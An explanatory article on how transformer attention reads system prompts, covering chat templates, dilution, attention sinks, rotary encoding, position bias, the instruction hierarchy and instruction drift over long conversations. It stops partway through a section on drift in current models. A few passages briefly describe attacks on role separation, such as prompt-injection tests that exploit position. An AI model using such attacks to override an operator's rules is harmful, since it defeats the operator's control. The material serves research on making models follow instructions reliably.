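# Attention to system prompts in language models, and whether training can shift it

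## What is a system prompt to a transformer, and how does attention read it?

A system prompt is text that a developer or operator places at the start of a language model's input to set rules for the whole conversation. It may give the model a name, restrict it to certain subjects, set the language of its replies or forbid it from revealing a password. Users usually don't see it. A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. To write a reply, the software picks one token, appends it to the sequence and runs the calculation again.

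Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network in which an operation called attention is the only one that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. A rule at the start of a long conversation can therefore affect the newest word only through attention, directly or via tokens in between. For this reason, researchers have asked how much attention goes to the system prompt, whether that amount affects the reply, and whether training can increase it.

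### From messages to one sequence

Chat software stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role (system, user or assistant) and content. A chat template, a small formatting script that comes with the model, turns the list into a single string. Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* describes the result as "still just a sequence of tokens".

A system message might be "Answer in English." while the user's message, in conflict with it, is "Answer in French. Introduce yourself." In the template of Llama 3, a family of open models from Meta, the sequence starts with a token that marks the beginning of the text. Then come a start-of-header marker, the ordinary word "system", an end-of-header marker, the English instruction and an end-of-turn marker. The user's message has the same frame, with the word "user" in the header. The sequence ends with a header containing the word "assistant",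 which makes a reply the likely continuation. Without that header, some models continue writing the user's message.

Other model families use other markers, and a marker means "system" only because the training examples used it that way. In the format that OpenAI documents for its open gpt-oss models, token number 200006 opens every message and token number 200007 closes it. The "system" message holds the model's identity, some dates and a setting for reasoning effort. The operator's rules go into a "developer" message, which OpenAI equates with what most people call the system prompt. Even Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, which were built from the same base model, use different markers, and Hugging Face warns that the wrong ones make such models drastically worse. Because markers vary, *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), an experiment that placed identical text under different roles,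 had to record the marker pairs for each model.

The words between the markers carry no role label. In *Instructional Segment Embedding*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain that a standard model represents a token by its identity and position, so "English" starts from the same vector in a system message as in a user message. Only a few marker tokens explicitly indicate rank, and Wu and colleagues expect that signal to fade in long inputs. To address this, they add a learned vector to every token that identifies its role as system, user, data or model output. On one set of attacks, this raised average robust accuracy by up to 18.68%.

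A model may also fail to use the markers that would let it tell the roles apart. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on about 2,300 examples in which the right answer treated the user's text as data for the system's task. They then swapped the contents of the two messages. The answers should have changed if the model was reading roles from the markers, but they stayed largely the same, because the model followed whichever text looked like a task from its training. Adding swapped examples to the training data reduced the problem, but further tests showed that the model also favored whatever was closest to the beginning of the text. Putting a few harmless general sentences before the key instruction cut its success against one attack from 100% to below 50%. This was narrow training on a small model, and commercial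 chat models may do better.

### Queries, keys and values

A transformer keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, at each token position. It begins as the token's embedding, a learned list of numbers, and every layer adds to it. A layer consists of an attention block, which moves information between positions, and a small network (an MLP) that works on each position separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that layers read from and add to, and that does no processing itself. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position to compute a score, or logit, for each candidate next token.

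The attention block contains many heads that run in parallel. Each head multiplies the residual vector at every position by three learned matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value. The query at the current position $t$ and the key at an earlier position $j$ determine how much weight the head gives to token $j$:

$$\alpha_{t,j} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{i=1}^{t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}$$

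Here $d$ is the number of entries in each query and key vector, often 64 or 128, and dividing by its square root keeps the dot products from growing with $d$. The rest of the formula is the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides the result by the total. The attention weights are therefore all positive and sum to one, so a token can gain weight only if others lose it.

The head then mixes the value vectors in those proportions:

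$$o_t = \sum_{j=1}^{t} \alpha_{t,j}\, v_j$$

An output matrix $W_O$ converts the mixture back to the size of the residual stream, and the layer adds the result to the stream along with the outputs of its other heads. Elhage and colleagues stress that the queries and keys, which determine where a head reads from, are separable from the values and output matrix, which determine what it takes from those tokens and how that affects later computation.

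Both sums stop at $t$ because a causal mask blocks attention to later tokens. The system prompt comes first, so the model processes "English" in the example without any information from the user's request for French. When it later processes the user's "French", it can use information from "English". By the final position, the user's tokens may already hold information from the system prompt, and a head that attends to those tokens picks up some of it. The attention weight on the system prompt does not measure this indirect route, or relay.

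The mask also keeps the system prompt's keys and values from changing once they are computed. Hugging Face's *Caching* explains that later text never alters the representation of a token the model has already processed. Software can therefore store past keys and values in a key-value cache and compute only those of the newest token. Servers can also store one copy of a common system prompt and reuse it across many requests, which Real Python's *key-value cache (KV cache)* calls prefix caching. A user's text therefore cannot change the stored system prompt, but it can change the queries at later positions, supply its own values, and add keys that enlarge the softmax denominator, which causes the effect known as dilution.

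### The system share

To follow a system prompt through a conversation, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, added up the attention weights on its tokens. If $S$ is the set of positions that the system prompt occupies, the system share at position $t$ is

$$\pi(t) = \sum_{j \in S} \alpha_{t,j}$$

It runs from 0 to 1. A context of five tokens is enough to compute one by hand. Shorten the system prompt to "Speak English" and the user's message to "Use French", and leave out every marker except one that opens the assistant's turn. The model is about to choose the first word of its reply, so the query comes from position 5. Suppose that one head produces these scores (invented for the example, and already divided by $\sqrt{d}$):

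| Position | Token | Source | Score | Exponential | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Speak | system | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | English | system | 1.39 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | Use | user | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | French | user | 1.10 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 5 | assistant marker | template | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

The exponentials add up to 10, and each weight is its exponential divided by 10. The system share is 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5. A head that spread its attention evenly would give the system prompt 0.4, so this head gives it somewhat more than its length alone would predict.

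*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a count of up to 1,024 heads for a Llama model of roughly 7 billion parameters, and each head has its own system share at every position. Li and colleagues, who studied how obedience drifts over long conversations, plotted their curves from a single head in the 24th layer of Llama 2 7B. An average over all heads could look quite different, and it could hide a few heads that attend closely to the system prompt. The share also depends on which tokens are included in $S$. The first token of a text often acts as an attention sink, drawing heavy weight while passing on little, so a researcher who counts the beginning-of-text marker as part of the system prompt may report a much larger share than one who does not.

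### Which instruction should win

Developers rely on a convention, the instruction hierarchy, to decide whether the reply should be in English, because this arithmetic doesn't settle it. System instructions override conflicting user instructions, and user instructions override text from tools or documents. Wallace and colleagues proposed the idea in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). OpenAI has since added a separate level for the developer's message, and its *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives the order as system, developer, user, tool.

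Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, turn the convention into a procedure. Start with $\mathcal{B}_0$, the set of all possible responses. Go down the ranks, and let $\mathcal{C}_i$ be the set of responses that the instructions at rank $i$ allow. Then

$$\mathcal{B}_i = \begin{cases} \mathcal{B}_{i-1} \cap \mathcal{C}_i & \text{if that intersection is not empty} \\ \mathcal{B}_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

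In the running example, the system message restricts the set to replies in English, while the user's instruction allows only replies in French. No reply is wholly in both languages, so the intersection is empty, the set stays as it was, and the model should introduce itself in English. If the user had asked for a reply of two sentences instead, the intersection would have contained many replies and the request would have stood. Applied to whole messages, the formula also discards instructions that don't conflict. If a user asked for two sentences in French, the model would ignore the requested length as well as the language, although Guo and colleagues say it should ignore only the conflicting instructions.

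*IH-Benchmark* (2026), a test suite for such conflicts, distinguishes the hierarchy, which concerns which of two incompatible instructions prevails, from ordinary instruction following, which concerns whether a response satisfies a given instruction. The distinction affects how to interpret test results, because a model that knew no French would get a perfect score on the running example by always answering in English, without ranking the instructions.

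OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, gives each policy and instruction a level of authority, and some policies are only defaults that a user's request can override. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* gives the example of a user who asks for a roast and should generally get one, despite a default against abuse. OpenAI rewrote much of the Model Spec in October 2026 but left the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged", as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put it in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) summarizes the arrangement as one in which the company sets limits, developers direct their applications within them, and users steer the model within both.

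The attention formula contains no term for any of these ranks. Wallace and colleagues found that training on examples of conflict gave much better robustness than a system message describing the hierarchy. A model that follows the hierarchy has learned to do so, and what it learned must work through the queries, keys, values and MLPs described above.

### Attention weight, influence and obedience

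It would be natural to read the system share of 0.5 in the toy example as a win for the system prompt, since the user's two tokens get only 0.4. But weight is only half of what a head does with a token. Zeng and colleagues split the score of a candidate next token into contributions from each head and each source token, a method called direct logit attribution. Setting aside a normalization step, the contribution of token $j$ through one head is

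$$c_j = \alpha_{t,j}\,(r \cdot W_O v_j)$$

where $r$ is the direction in the residual stream that raises the candidate's score. The attention weight is one factor. The other depends on the value vector, and it can be large, tiny or negative.

Suppose the first word will be either "I" or "Je". Suppose also that, with an attention weight of 1, the value copied from "English" would shift the difference between their scores by 1 toward "I", and the value copied from "French" would shift it by 2 toward "Je". The other three tokens have no effect. With the weights in the table, "English" contributes 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 toward "I" and "French" contributes 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 toward "Je". The head therefore shifts the difference by 0.2 toward "Je", even though the system prompt holds the larger share of its attention.

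Influence is the difference the system prompt makes to the output, and a single head accounts for a small part of it. Other heads may have the opposite effect, the MLPs transform what the heads deliver, and relays bring in information from the system prompt that doesn't show up in the direct attention weights on its tokens. A more complete test is to delete or change the instruction and measure how the model's output probabilities change.

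A model obeys a system prompt if its finished reply complies with the prompt's rules. Suppose the system prompt tells the model to answer in English. If the model replies in French and apologizes for not using English, it has disobeyed, even though the prompt plainly influenced what it wrote. If the user writes in English and doesn't ask for another language, the model would probably have answered in English anyway, so its obedience is no evidence that the system prompt had any effect. OpenAI's results for GPT-5 Mini measure obedience in this sense. On a test of conflicts between system and user instructions, the model scored 0.84 before extra training on the instruction hierarchy and 0.95 after it, but we can't tell from these scores whether any attention weight on the system prompt increased.

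## Why does a distant token receive more or less attention?

A system prompt stays at the start of the context, so as the conversation grows, more tokens compete with it for attention and it gets farther from the token the model is about to write. Because each head's attention weights sum to one, the added tokens lower the system prompt's share unless the head's scores change to compensate. The effect of distance depends on what each head has learned.

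### Dilution

Take one head at one position. The system prompt has $P$ tokens and the rest of the context has $N$. Write $A$ for the average exponentiated score of the prompt's tokens and $B$ for the average over the other tokens. The softmax then gives the prompt a share of

$$\pi = \frac{PA}{PA + NB} = \frac{P e^{b}}{P e^{b} + N}, \qquad b = \ln\frac{A}{B}$$

Dividing top and bottom by $B$ gives the second form. Here $b$ is the prompt's logit advantage. If all the prompt's tokens had one score and all the other tokens had another, $b$ would be the difference between the two scores. In the five-token example with "Speak English" and "Use French", the exponentials average 2.5 for the system prompt and 1.67 for the rest, so $b$ = ln 1.5, or about 0.41, and the formula gives the prompt's share as 0.5.

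For a prompt of 100 tokens, the formula gives these values:

| Total tokens | Share with b = 0 | Share with b = 3 | b needed for a share of one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 69% | 2.2 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 17% | 4.6 |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 2% | 6.9 |

With $b$ = 0, an average prompt token gets the same weight as an average token elsewhere. With $b$ = 3 it gets about 20 times the weight, but the prompt as a whole still gets only 2% of the attention in the longest context. The prompt gets half the attention when $Pe^b = N$, or $b = \ln(N/P)$, so $b$ must increase by about 2.3 each time the context grows tenfold to keep that share. The prompt's stored keys are fixed, so this increase must come from later queries that match them better, or from later tokens whose keys match those queries less well.

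Because $A$ is an average of exponentials, a single token can account for the whole advantage. If one of 100 prompt tokens scores about 7.6 and all other tokens, inside and outside the prompt, score 0, then $b$ is 3. A head that concentrates its attention on one relevant word can therefore resist dilution much better than a head that spreads its attention over the whole prompt.

Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, derives a limit on this resistance. Each layer normalizes its input before attention, which bounds the size of the scores. If the highest and lowest scores for a query differ by at most $\Delta$, no token can get a weight above $e^{\Delta}/n$, where $n$ is the number of tokens the query can see. A prompt of $P$ tokens can therefore get at most $Pe^{\Delta}/n$ of the attention. If $P$ and $\Delta$ stay fixed, this share approaches zero as the context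 grows.

In practice this ceiling can be very high. In Pythia-160m, a small open model, Xiang measured a median spread of about 2 before training and 17 to 18 in layers 1 to 3 after training. Since $e^{17}$ is about 24 million, a spread of 17 means the ceiling for a 100-token prompt would drop below 100% only after 2.4 billion tokens. The proof shows that the prompt's share must fade eventually, but a trained head could still keep attending to the system prompt throughout any real conversation.

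### Attention sinks

The softmax forces a head's weights to sum to one even when the context holds nothing the head can use. Many heads then put most of their weight on the first token, the usual attention sink. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) came across this effect in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* while trying to save memory by keeping only the most recent keys and values. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. On a book of 65,000 tokens, Llama 2 13B had a perplexity of 5,158 when it could attend only to the latest 1,024 tokens. Perplexity was 5.40 when they kept the book's first four tokens and the latest 1,020. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their position mattered far more than their content.

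Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, counted a head as having a sink if it gave the first token more than 30% of its attention on average. On texts of 64 tokens, 99% of the heads in Llama 3 8B met this condition, both before and after chat training. The first token's key points in nearly the same direction as most queries, which produces high scores. Its value vector is unusually small, so a head that attends to it adds little to the residual stream. Gu and colleagues also trained models of up to 1 billion parameters with sigmoid attention, in which the weights don't have to sum to one, and found no sinks.

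Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, found a head in Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, that attends to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe. Otherwise it attends to a sink, the marker at the beginning of the text, which amounts to doing nothing. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that sinks protect a model from over-mixing. Every attention layer blends information from different positions, and after many layers the vectors could become too similar to tell apart. A head that puts its weight on a token that carries little information leaves the other vectors largely unchanged.

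A sink greatly reduces the system share. Suppose the sink counts as much in the softmax as 9,000 ordinary tokens, and the prompt has 100 tokens with $b$ = 0. In a context of about 1,000 tokens, the sink takes 90% of the attention and the prompt gets 1%, compared with 10% without the sink. At 10,000 tokens the prompt gets about 0.5%, so its share has fallen by a factor of about two, where without the sink it would have fallen by a factor of ten. Relative to the rest of the text, the prompt has still dropped from 10% to 1%, and because the sink passes on so little, that ratio better reflects the content the head delivers. A low system share in a head with a strong sink may only mean that the head is mostly idle.

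### Rotary encoding and the cost of distance

Without some form of position encoding, the score between a query and a key would be the same at any distance. Most current models use rotary position embedding, or RoPE, which rotates queries and keys by angles that grow with their positions. It splits each vector of $d$ numbers into $d/2$ pairs and treats each pair as an arrow in a plane. At position $t$, pair number $m$ turns by $t g_m$ radians, where $g_m = \theta^{-2(m-1)/d}$. When the model compares a query at position $t$ with a key at position $j$, only the difference between their rotations remains:

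$$s_{t,j} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \sum_{m=1}^{d/2} \lVert q^{(m)} \rVert \, \lVert k^{(m)} \rVert \cos\big(\varphi_m + (t-j)\, g_m\big)$$

Here $\varphi_m$ is the angle between the two arrows before rotation. The fastest pair turns by 1 radian per token. With the original base $\theta$ = 10,000, the slowest pair turns by roughly 1/10,000 of a radian per token.

The developers of RoPE argued that it makes attention decay with distance. If the query and key start out aligned, every cosine is 1 at distance zero. As the distance grows, the pairs rotate by different angles and the sum of the cosines shrinks. *RoPE is Dead, Long Live RoPE* (2026), which proposes a new encoding, still describes an average decay that RoPE can induce and that favors nearby text.

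Barbero and colleagues object that real queries and keys don't have to start out aligned. If they start at an angle, rotation can bring them closer together as distance grows, which raises the score. They prove that for any query and any distance, there is a key whose score is highest at exactly that distance. They also prove that for random queries and keys drawn from a normal distribution, the expected score is zero at every distance, so it does not decay.

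Their measurements in Gemma 7B showed that queries and keys at every layer were longest in the slowest pairs, where distance changes the score least. The paper proposes that these pairs carry meaning. A few heads used the fastest pairs to attend to a fixed position, such as the previous token.

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does prove a decay for RoPE, under narrower conditions. It assumes that only the slowest-rotating pair of dimensions matters, that query and key start nearly aligned, and that the rotation never passes half a turn. Attention then falls exponentially with the square of the distance, but very gently, because the angle per token is so small. The two sets of proofs are compatible because they assume different starting angles between query and key. Whether a given head gives less attention to a distant system prompt depends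 on its learned queries and keys.

The base also matters. Suppose a head's advantage of 3 for the system prompt comes entirely from a pair that turns by 1/10,000 of a radian per token. At a distance of 10,000 tokens, the pair has turned by 1 radian, which has a cosine of 0.54, so the advantage shrinks to 1.6. The 100-token prompt then gets about 5% of the attention, compared with 17% from dilution alone. Llama 3 uses a base of 500,000, so its slowest pair turns by only about 0.02 radians over the same distance and the share stays at about 17%. With the old base of 10,000, that pair would go around twice within Llama 3's context of 128,000 tokens, so a good match could turn into a bad one and back again.

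Barbero and colleagues tried a more direct fix by removing the rotation from the slowest quarter of the pairs. In models of 2 billion parameters with a context of 8,000 tokens, perplexity on one dataset fell from 4.46 to 4.44. The gain is small but fits their claim that the slow pairs work better without rotation.

### Heads that fetch distant text

Some heads overcome both dilution and distance. Researchers find them with the needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides a short passage in a long, irrelevant text and asks a question that the passage answers. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) describes a score that credits a head for each token of the hidden passage that the model writes while the head's attention is highest on that token. A head that did this for six tokens of a ten-token passage would score 0.6 on that test. Heads with high scores are called retrieval heads.

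*Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024), which introduced the method, argues that retrieval heads are what let models use facts from anywhere in a long input. It found that a model keeps the same retrieval heads after further training on long texts or on chat. It also explains why some methods of compressing the context lose facts: they remove the parts that the retrieval heads would have attended to.

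In the dilution formula, a retrieval head has a very large $b$ for the few tokens relevant at that moment and a small one for nearly everything else. An average over all heads hides this difference. But the score measures only copying. If the system prompt contains a product's price and the user asks for it, a retrieval head can copy it. "Answer in English" contains no text for the model to copy into its reply, so the test can't identify which heads, if any, carry such a rule over a long distance.

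### How the causal mask favors early tokens

Attention weights in a single layer don't show how information from one token reaches another indirectly, through intermediate tokens over several layers. The causal mask makes this indirect route favor early tokens, because every later token can attend to the first token and pass its information on, while only a few can do so for a token near the end.

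Three tokens are enough to see the effect. Suppose that each attends equally to itself and to all earlier tokens. In one layer, the third token takes a third of its content from each position. In the next layer it reads vectors that are already mixtures, and the first token is in all of them. Multiplying the weights along every path gives the original content of the third position:

| Setting | From token 1 | From token 2 | From token 3 |
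|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Two layers | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| Three layers | 79% | 18% | 4% |
| Two layers, half of each vector carried over unchanged | 32% | 24% | 44% |

Wu and colleagues prove that in a network made only of attention layers, this process continues until all the content comes from the first token. They left open the question of why real models don't collapse this way. The last line of the table suggests that the residual stream prevents it by letting recent tokens keep much of their own content. Influence is therefore U-shaped, with tokens at the beginning and end of the context having the most.

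*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) generalizes this. In its model, the first token dominates at infinite depth only if the attention layers' total contribution, relative to what the residual stream carries over, grows without limit. Across 30 combinations of models and datasets, the average gap between the predicted profiles and the measured influence of each input token was 0.09, compared with 0.62 for the attention-only theory.

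The U-shape is present before any training. In *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, Chowdhury (2026) gave a 24-layer Qwen2 model random weights and measured how sensitive the final position was to each input token. The profile was U-shaped and practically the same with and without rotary encoding. Training preserved the overall shape but added spikes at the boundaries between documents. Wu and colleagues found that their small trained networks were less accurate at middle positions only when the training data favored answers at the first and last positions. The two studies measured different things, sensitivity and accuracy, and Chowdhury warns that sensitivity is not the same as the ability to retrieve a fact. Architecture seems to create the bias toward the beginning and end of the input, while training determines how much that bias affects the answers.

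Chowdhury's formula for attention without residual connections also shows that relays partly offset dilution as layers are added. With uniform attention, the first 100 of 10,000 tokens get 1% of the weight in a single layer. Summed over all routes, their share of the content is 5.6% after two layers and 32% after four. If the context grows to 100,000 tokens, the share after four layers falls to about 9%, a much smaller drop than the tenfold fall in direct attention. Xiang proves that in full transformers of fixed depth with bounded scores, relays similarly slow the fading of the prompt by logarithmic factors but can't stop it.

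A preference for nearby text adds another pull. Some models have used a decay mask, which subtracts a fixed amount $m$ from the score for each token of distance. In any one layer the nearest token then has an edge over all others. Wu and colleagues show that over $t$ layers the greatest total influence comes from a distance of about

$$x^* = \frac{t}{e^{m} - 1}$$

For $m$ = 0.1 and $t$ = 24, the peak is 228 tokens back. Doubling the number of layers moves it to 456 tokens, and doubling $m$ moves it to 108. Attention within each layer favors recent text, but the stack as a whole favors text further back. Rotary encoding can produce the same two opposing effects in a milder form. A plot of attention weights from one layer may therefore mislead readers about which part of the context has the most influence overall.

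### Lost in the middle

In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues described the U-shape's practical effect on models' performance and named it "lost in the middle". They gave models a question and several documents, one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. GPT-3.5's accuracy could drop by more than 20 percentage points when the document was in the middle.

The effect is now small on the same kind of test. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed the answer at one of five positions among 20 documents. In English, the gap between the best and worst position was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 and 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4, compared with 6.8 for Qwen3-1.7B, a far smaller model. In Arabic, the gap for DeepSeek-V4 was 6.2 points. Most models still had a U-shaped curve, but it was much flatter, and reasoning before answering flattened it further.

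On harder tests, models can still do much worse when the relevant text is in the middle of a long context. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed a school math problem either in the middle or at the end of a long text. When the problem was surrounded by worked solutions to other problems in a 64,000-token context, MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of the problems at the end and 8% in the middle. Three of four newer models scored within 6 points of their end score in the same test. But all four scored 16 to 56 points lower in the middle when the surrounding problems were unanswered. Each figure is based on only 50 problems, so the exact sizes of these gaps are uncertain.

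Dilution explains these failures poorly. Unrelated prose of the same length did little harm to most of the models tested. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 32 points at 8,000 tokens but only 18 at 64,000, although a longer context should dilute attention more. In the five older models, 76% of the wrong answers to problems in the middle matched the answer to a surrounding problem, compared with 22% for problems at the end. It seems that the models could usually read the middle but often worked on the wrong problem. In the formula's terms, the competing text had a high score, which hurts more than many irrelevant tokens.

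A system prompt benefits from being at the beginning, where models in the document tests did comparatively well. Zhang and colleagues compared only the middle and the end, so their results don't show how an instruction at the beginning would fare against later text that looks like an instruction. A rule halfway through a very long system prompt may also be at a disadvantage compared with the first rule, since Chowdhury argues that smaller U-shapes form inside any stretch of text with clear boundaries.

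### Windows, length scaling and sparse attention

Developers can change which tokens enter the softmax. In sliding-window attention, each token attends only to the latest $w$ tokens, itself included. This limits how many tokens compete for attention, but a system prompt outside the window receives no direct attention. Its content can then reach the current position only through intermediate tokens, moving at most $w - 1$ positions per layer. With a window of 1,001 tokens, information from 10,000 tokens back needs at least ten layers to arrive. Wu and colleagues show that a smaller window weakens the bias toward the first token without removing it. In a model that combines windowed layers with ordinary ones, tokens can still attend directly to the system prompt in the ordinary layers.

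The streaming method of Xiao and colleagues adds the first four tokens of the text to the window, which keeps the model fluent over millions of tokens. In the Llama 3 chat template, those four tokens reach only to the end of the system message's header, so the method would keep the header but drop the instruction that follows it. A model can therefore stay fluent in a long conversation after it has lost access to its instructions.

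Scalable-Softmax, which Nakanishi proposed in 2025, leaves every token in place and sharpens the scores as the context grows. As Xiang describes it, the method multiplies all scores by $s \ln n$, where $n$ is the number of tokens and $s$ is a constant. If the prompt's tokens score $z$ higher than the others before scaling, their advantage becomes

$$b = s z \ln n, \qquad e^{b} = n^{sz}$$

The advantage now grows with the logarithm of the length, as does the advantage needed to offset dilution. If a head's scaled advantage is 3 at 1,000 tokens, it rises to 4 at 10,000 tokens and 5 at 100,000. The 100-token prompt's share of attention falls from 69% to 36% and then to 13%. With a constant advantage, it would fall to 17% and then to 2%. If $sz$ is 1 or more, the share doesn't fall.

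Length scaling multiplies all of a head's scores by the same factor, which grows with context length. If the head scores a user's demand higher than the system prompt, a longer context therefore widens the gap. The scaling can counteract dilution by irrelevant text, but it doesn't give the system prompt priority over relevant text that conflicts with it.

Sparse attention selects a limited number of earlier tokens for each query and runs the softmax over those alone. Suppose the model selects 2,000 tokens, including all 100 tokens of the system prompt. With $b$ = 0, the prompt's share is 5%, whether the full context has 10,000 tokens or 100,000. The gain over full attention is likely to be smaller in practice, because the selected competitors are the ones with high scores, which lowers $b$. If the selection leaves out the prompt, its direct share is zero, as with a window. But unlike a window,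 which drops text because of its distance, a sparse model can keep a distant token that its selection step rates as relevant.

Three of the four newer models that Zhang and colleagues tested use sparse attention, such as DeepSeek's version. All four lost accuracy when the target problem was placed among other unanswered problems, so reading fewer tokens did not by itself prevent confusion between similar pieces of text. Because the models also differ from their predecessors in training and other parts of their design, the tests don't show whether sparse attention reduced or increased the confusion.

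## Does attention to the system prompt fall as a conversation grows, and does obedience fall with it?

The dilution formula gives the system share for a head whose scores stay the same, but in a conversation the scores can change with every message. In 2024, Li and colleagues measured the share in conversations and found that it fell. They proposed this fall as a cause of instruction drift, the gradual loss of obedience to the system prompt over a long conversation. Later studies have found drift in newer models too, but few measured attention, and some of their results suggest other causes.

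### A benchmark for instruction drift

Li and colleagues wrote 100 system prompts in five categories: multiple-choice answers, characters, answer formats, facts to remember, and languages. Each prompt comes with a probe question and a short Python function that scores the answer from 0 to 1. For "Always reply in French", the probe question is what the model does in London as a tourist, and the function returns a language detector's confidence that the answer is in French.

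Two copies of the same model talk to each other for eight rounds, each under its own system prompt. One copy plays the user and the other is the agent under test. To test the agent in a given round, the software goes back to that point, replaces the user's message with the probe question and scores the agent's new answer. The probe never enters the conversation, so it can't influence later rounds.

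In 200 conversations between two copies of the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, with random pairs of system prompts, the copy acting as the assistant gradually stopped following its own prompt. GPT-3.5 drifted less, but its stability still fell by 10%. The Llama assistant also began to follow the system prompt of the copy simulating the user, which it could only infer from that copy's messages. If the simulated user was told to be joyful, for example, the assistant's answers might become more joyful. Drift still occurred when the simulated user had no system prompt, so it doesn't require a competing instruction.

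### Flat within a reply, lower in the next

Li and colleagues tracked one attention head in Llama 2 7B over 12 conversations. The share of its attention on the system prompt stayed almost constant while the agent wrote a reply, but dropped sharply from one reply to the next.

Simple dilution predicts a different curve. Suppose a head attends evenly to all tokens, the system prompt has 100 tokens, each user message has 50 and each reply has 200. The system prompt gets 67% of the attention at the start of the first reply and 29% at its end. The user's next message lowers its share only to 25%. Most of the fall should happen while the model is writing, because replies add the most tokens. To hold the share at 67% throughout the first reply, the system prompt's logit advantage would have to rise from 0 to 1.6, then fall again when the user's next message arrives.

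Li and colleagues explain the steps with a geometric argument about convex cones. A convex cone is a set of vectors that also contains every sum of its members with positive weights. Attention weights are always positive, so a head's output is such a sum. The argument makes several simplifying assumptions:

- The vectors of the system prompt's tokens lie close to a cone with few dimensions.
- The value and output matrices of every head map vectors in this cone back into it.
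- The model has no MLPs or normalization, and its final vector, scaled to length one, becomes the embedding of the next token.

Under these assumptions, everything the model writes stays close to the original cone. The user's words come from elsewhere and can add new directions, which widens the cone. Li and colleagues treat the ratio of the old cone's volume to the new one's as a rough counterpart of the system share. They show that, up to a constant factor, this ratio is at most

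$$\epsilon^{\,d_2 - d_1}$$

where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the numbers of dimensions before and after the user's message, and $\epsilon$ (between 0 and 1) is the tolerance for vectors that lie slightly outside the cone. With $\epsilon$ = 0.5, ten new dimensions shrink the bound by a factor of about a thousand.

The argument is weak where it moves from the cone's volume to attention. If the model writes a token whose vector is identical to one in the system prompt, the cone doesn't change, but the new token's key still enters the softmax and takes weight from the prompt. The argument therefore explains why the cone's volume would plateau, but not why attention would. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the argument ignores how tokens are distributed within the cones.

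They also prove that if the user's tokens were random, the cone would almost certainly widen to the whole space after about four times as many tokens as the model has dimensions. For the 70B model, which has 8,192 dimensions, that is about 33,000 tokens. The result illustrates a tendency, but no conversation with this model could get that long, because Llama 2's context window is only an eighth of that length.

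### Do attention and obedience fall together?

The drift curve comes from the 70B model, but the attention curve comes from that single head of the 7B model. Li and colleagues say the observation shows "merely the co-occurrence" of drift and attention decay. To test whether the decay causes the drift, they used a method called split-softmax to raise attention to the system prompt while the model was running. In their conclusion, they also give a more basic cause, which is that developers trained such models on plain text or single exchanges and then used them for long conversations.

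Madani, Saha and Srihari (2024), in *Steering Conversational Large Language Models for Long Emotional Support Conversations*, measured attention and obedience in the same models. They had Llama 2 and Llama 3 chat models continue conversations with a person in distress. The system message named a strategy for the model to use, such as offering a different perspective, and a classifier judged whether the reply used it. They measured attention by averaging the weight on each strategy token over all heads and layers. They noticed that replies became more generic as the conversations got longer, whatever the strategy.

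They then moved all but the latest message of the dialogue into the system message, ahead of the strategy. In Llama 2 7B, accuracy rose from 14% to 77%, and attention per strategy token more than tripled. These results fit the attention-decay hypothesis, but the change also removed most of the back-and-forth format, which might have led the model to make ordinary small talk.

Attention and accuracy didn't always rise together. Madani and colleagues tested versions that kept one, three or five recent messages in the dialogue and placed the older history either before or after the strategy. In Llama 3 8B, placing the older history after the strategy lowered attention to the strategy but raised accuracy in all three cases. With three recent messages, accuracy rose from 71% to 80%, although the strategy tokens got about a fifth less attention. Average attention is therefore at best a rough guide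 to obedience, even within one model.

### Drift in current models

Drift still occurs in models from 2026. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, ran 1,200 conversations of 28 turns with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B. Each model played a student with frequent or occasional ADHD symptoms who tells a friend about the school day. After every four turns, four language models that couldn't see the persona's description rated how strongly the latest messages showed 18 symptoms. They rated each symptom from 0 to 3, for a maximum total of 54.

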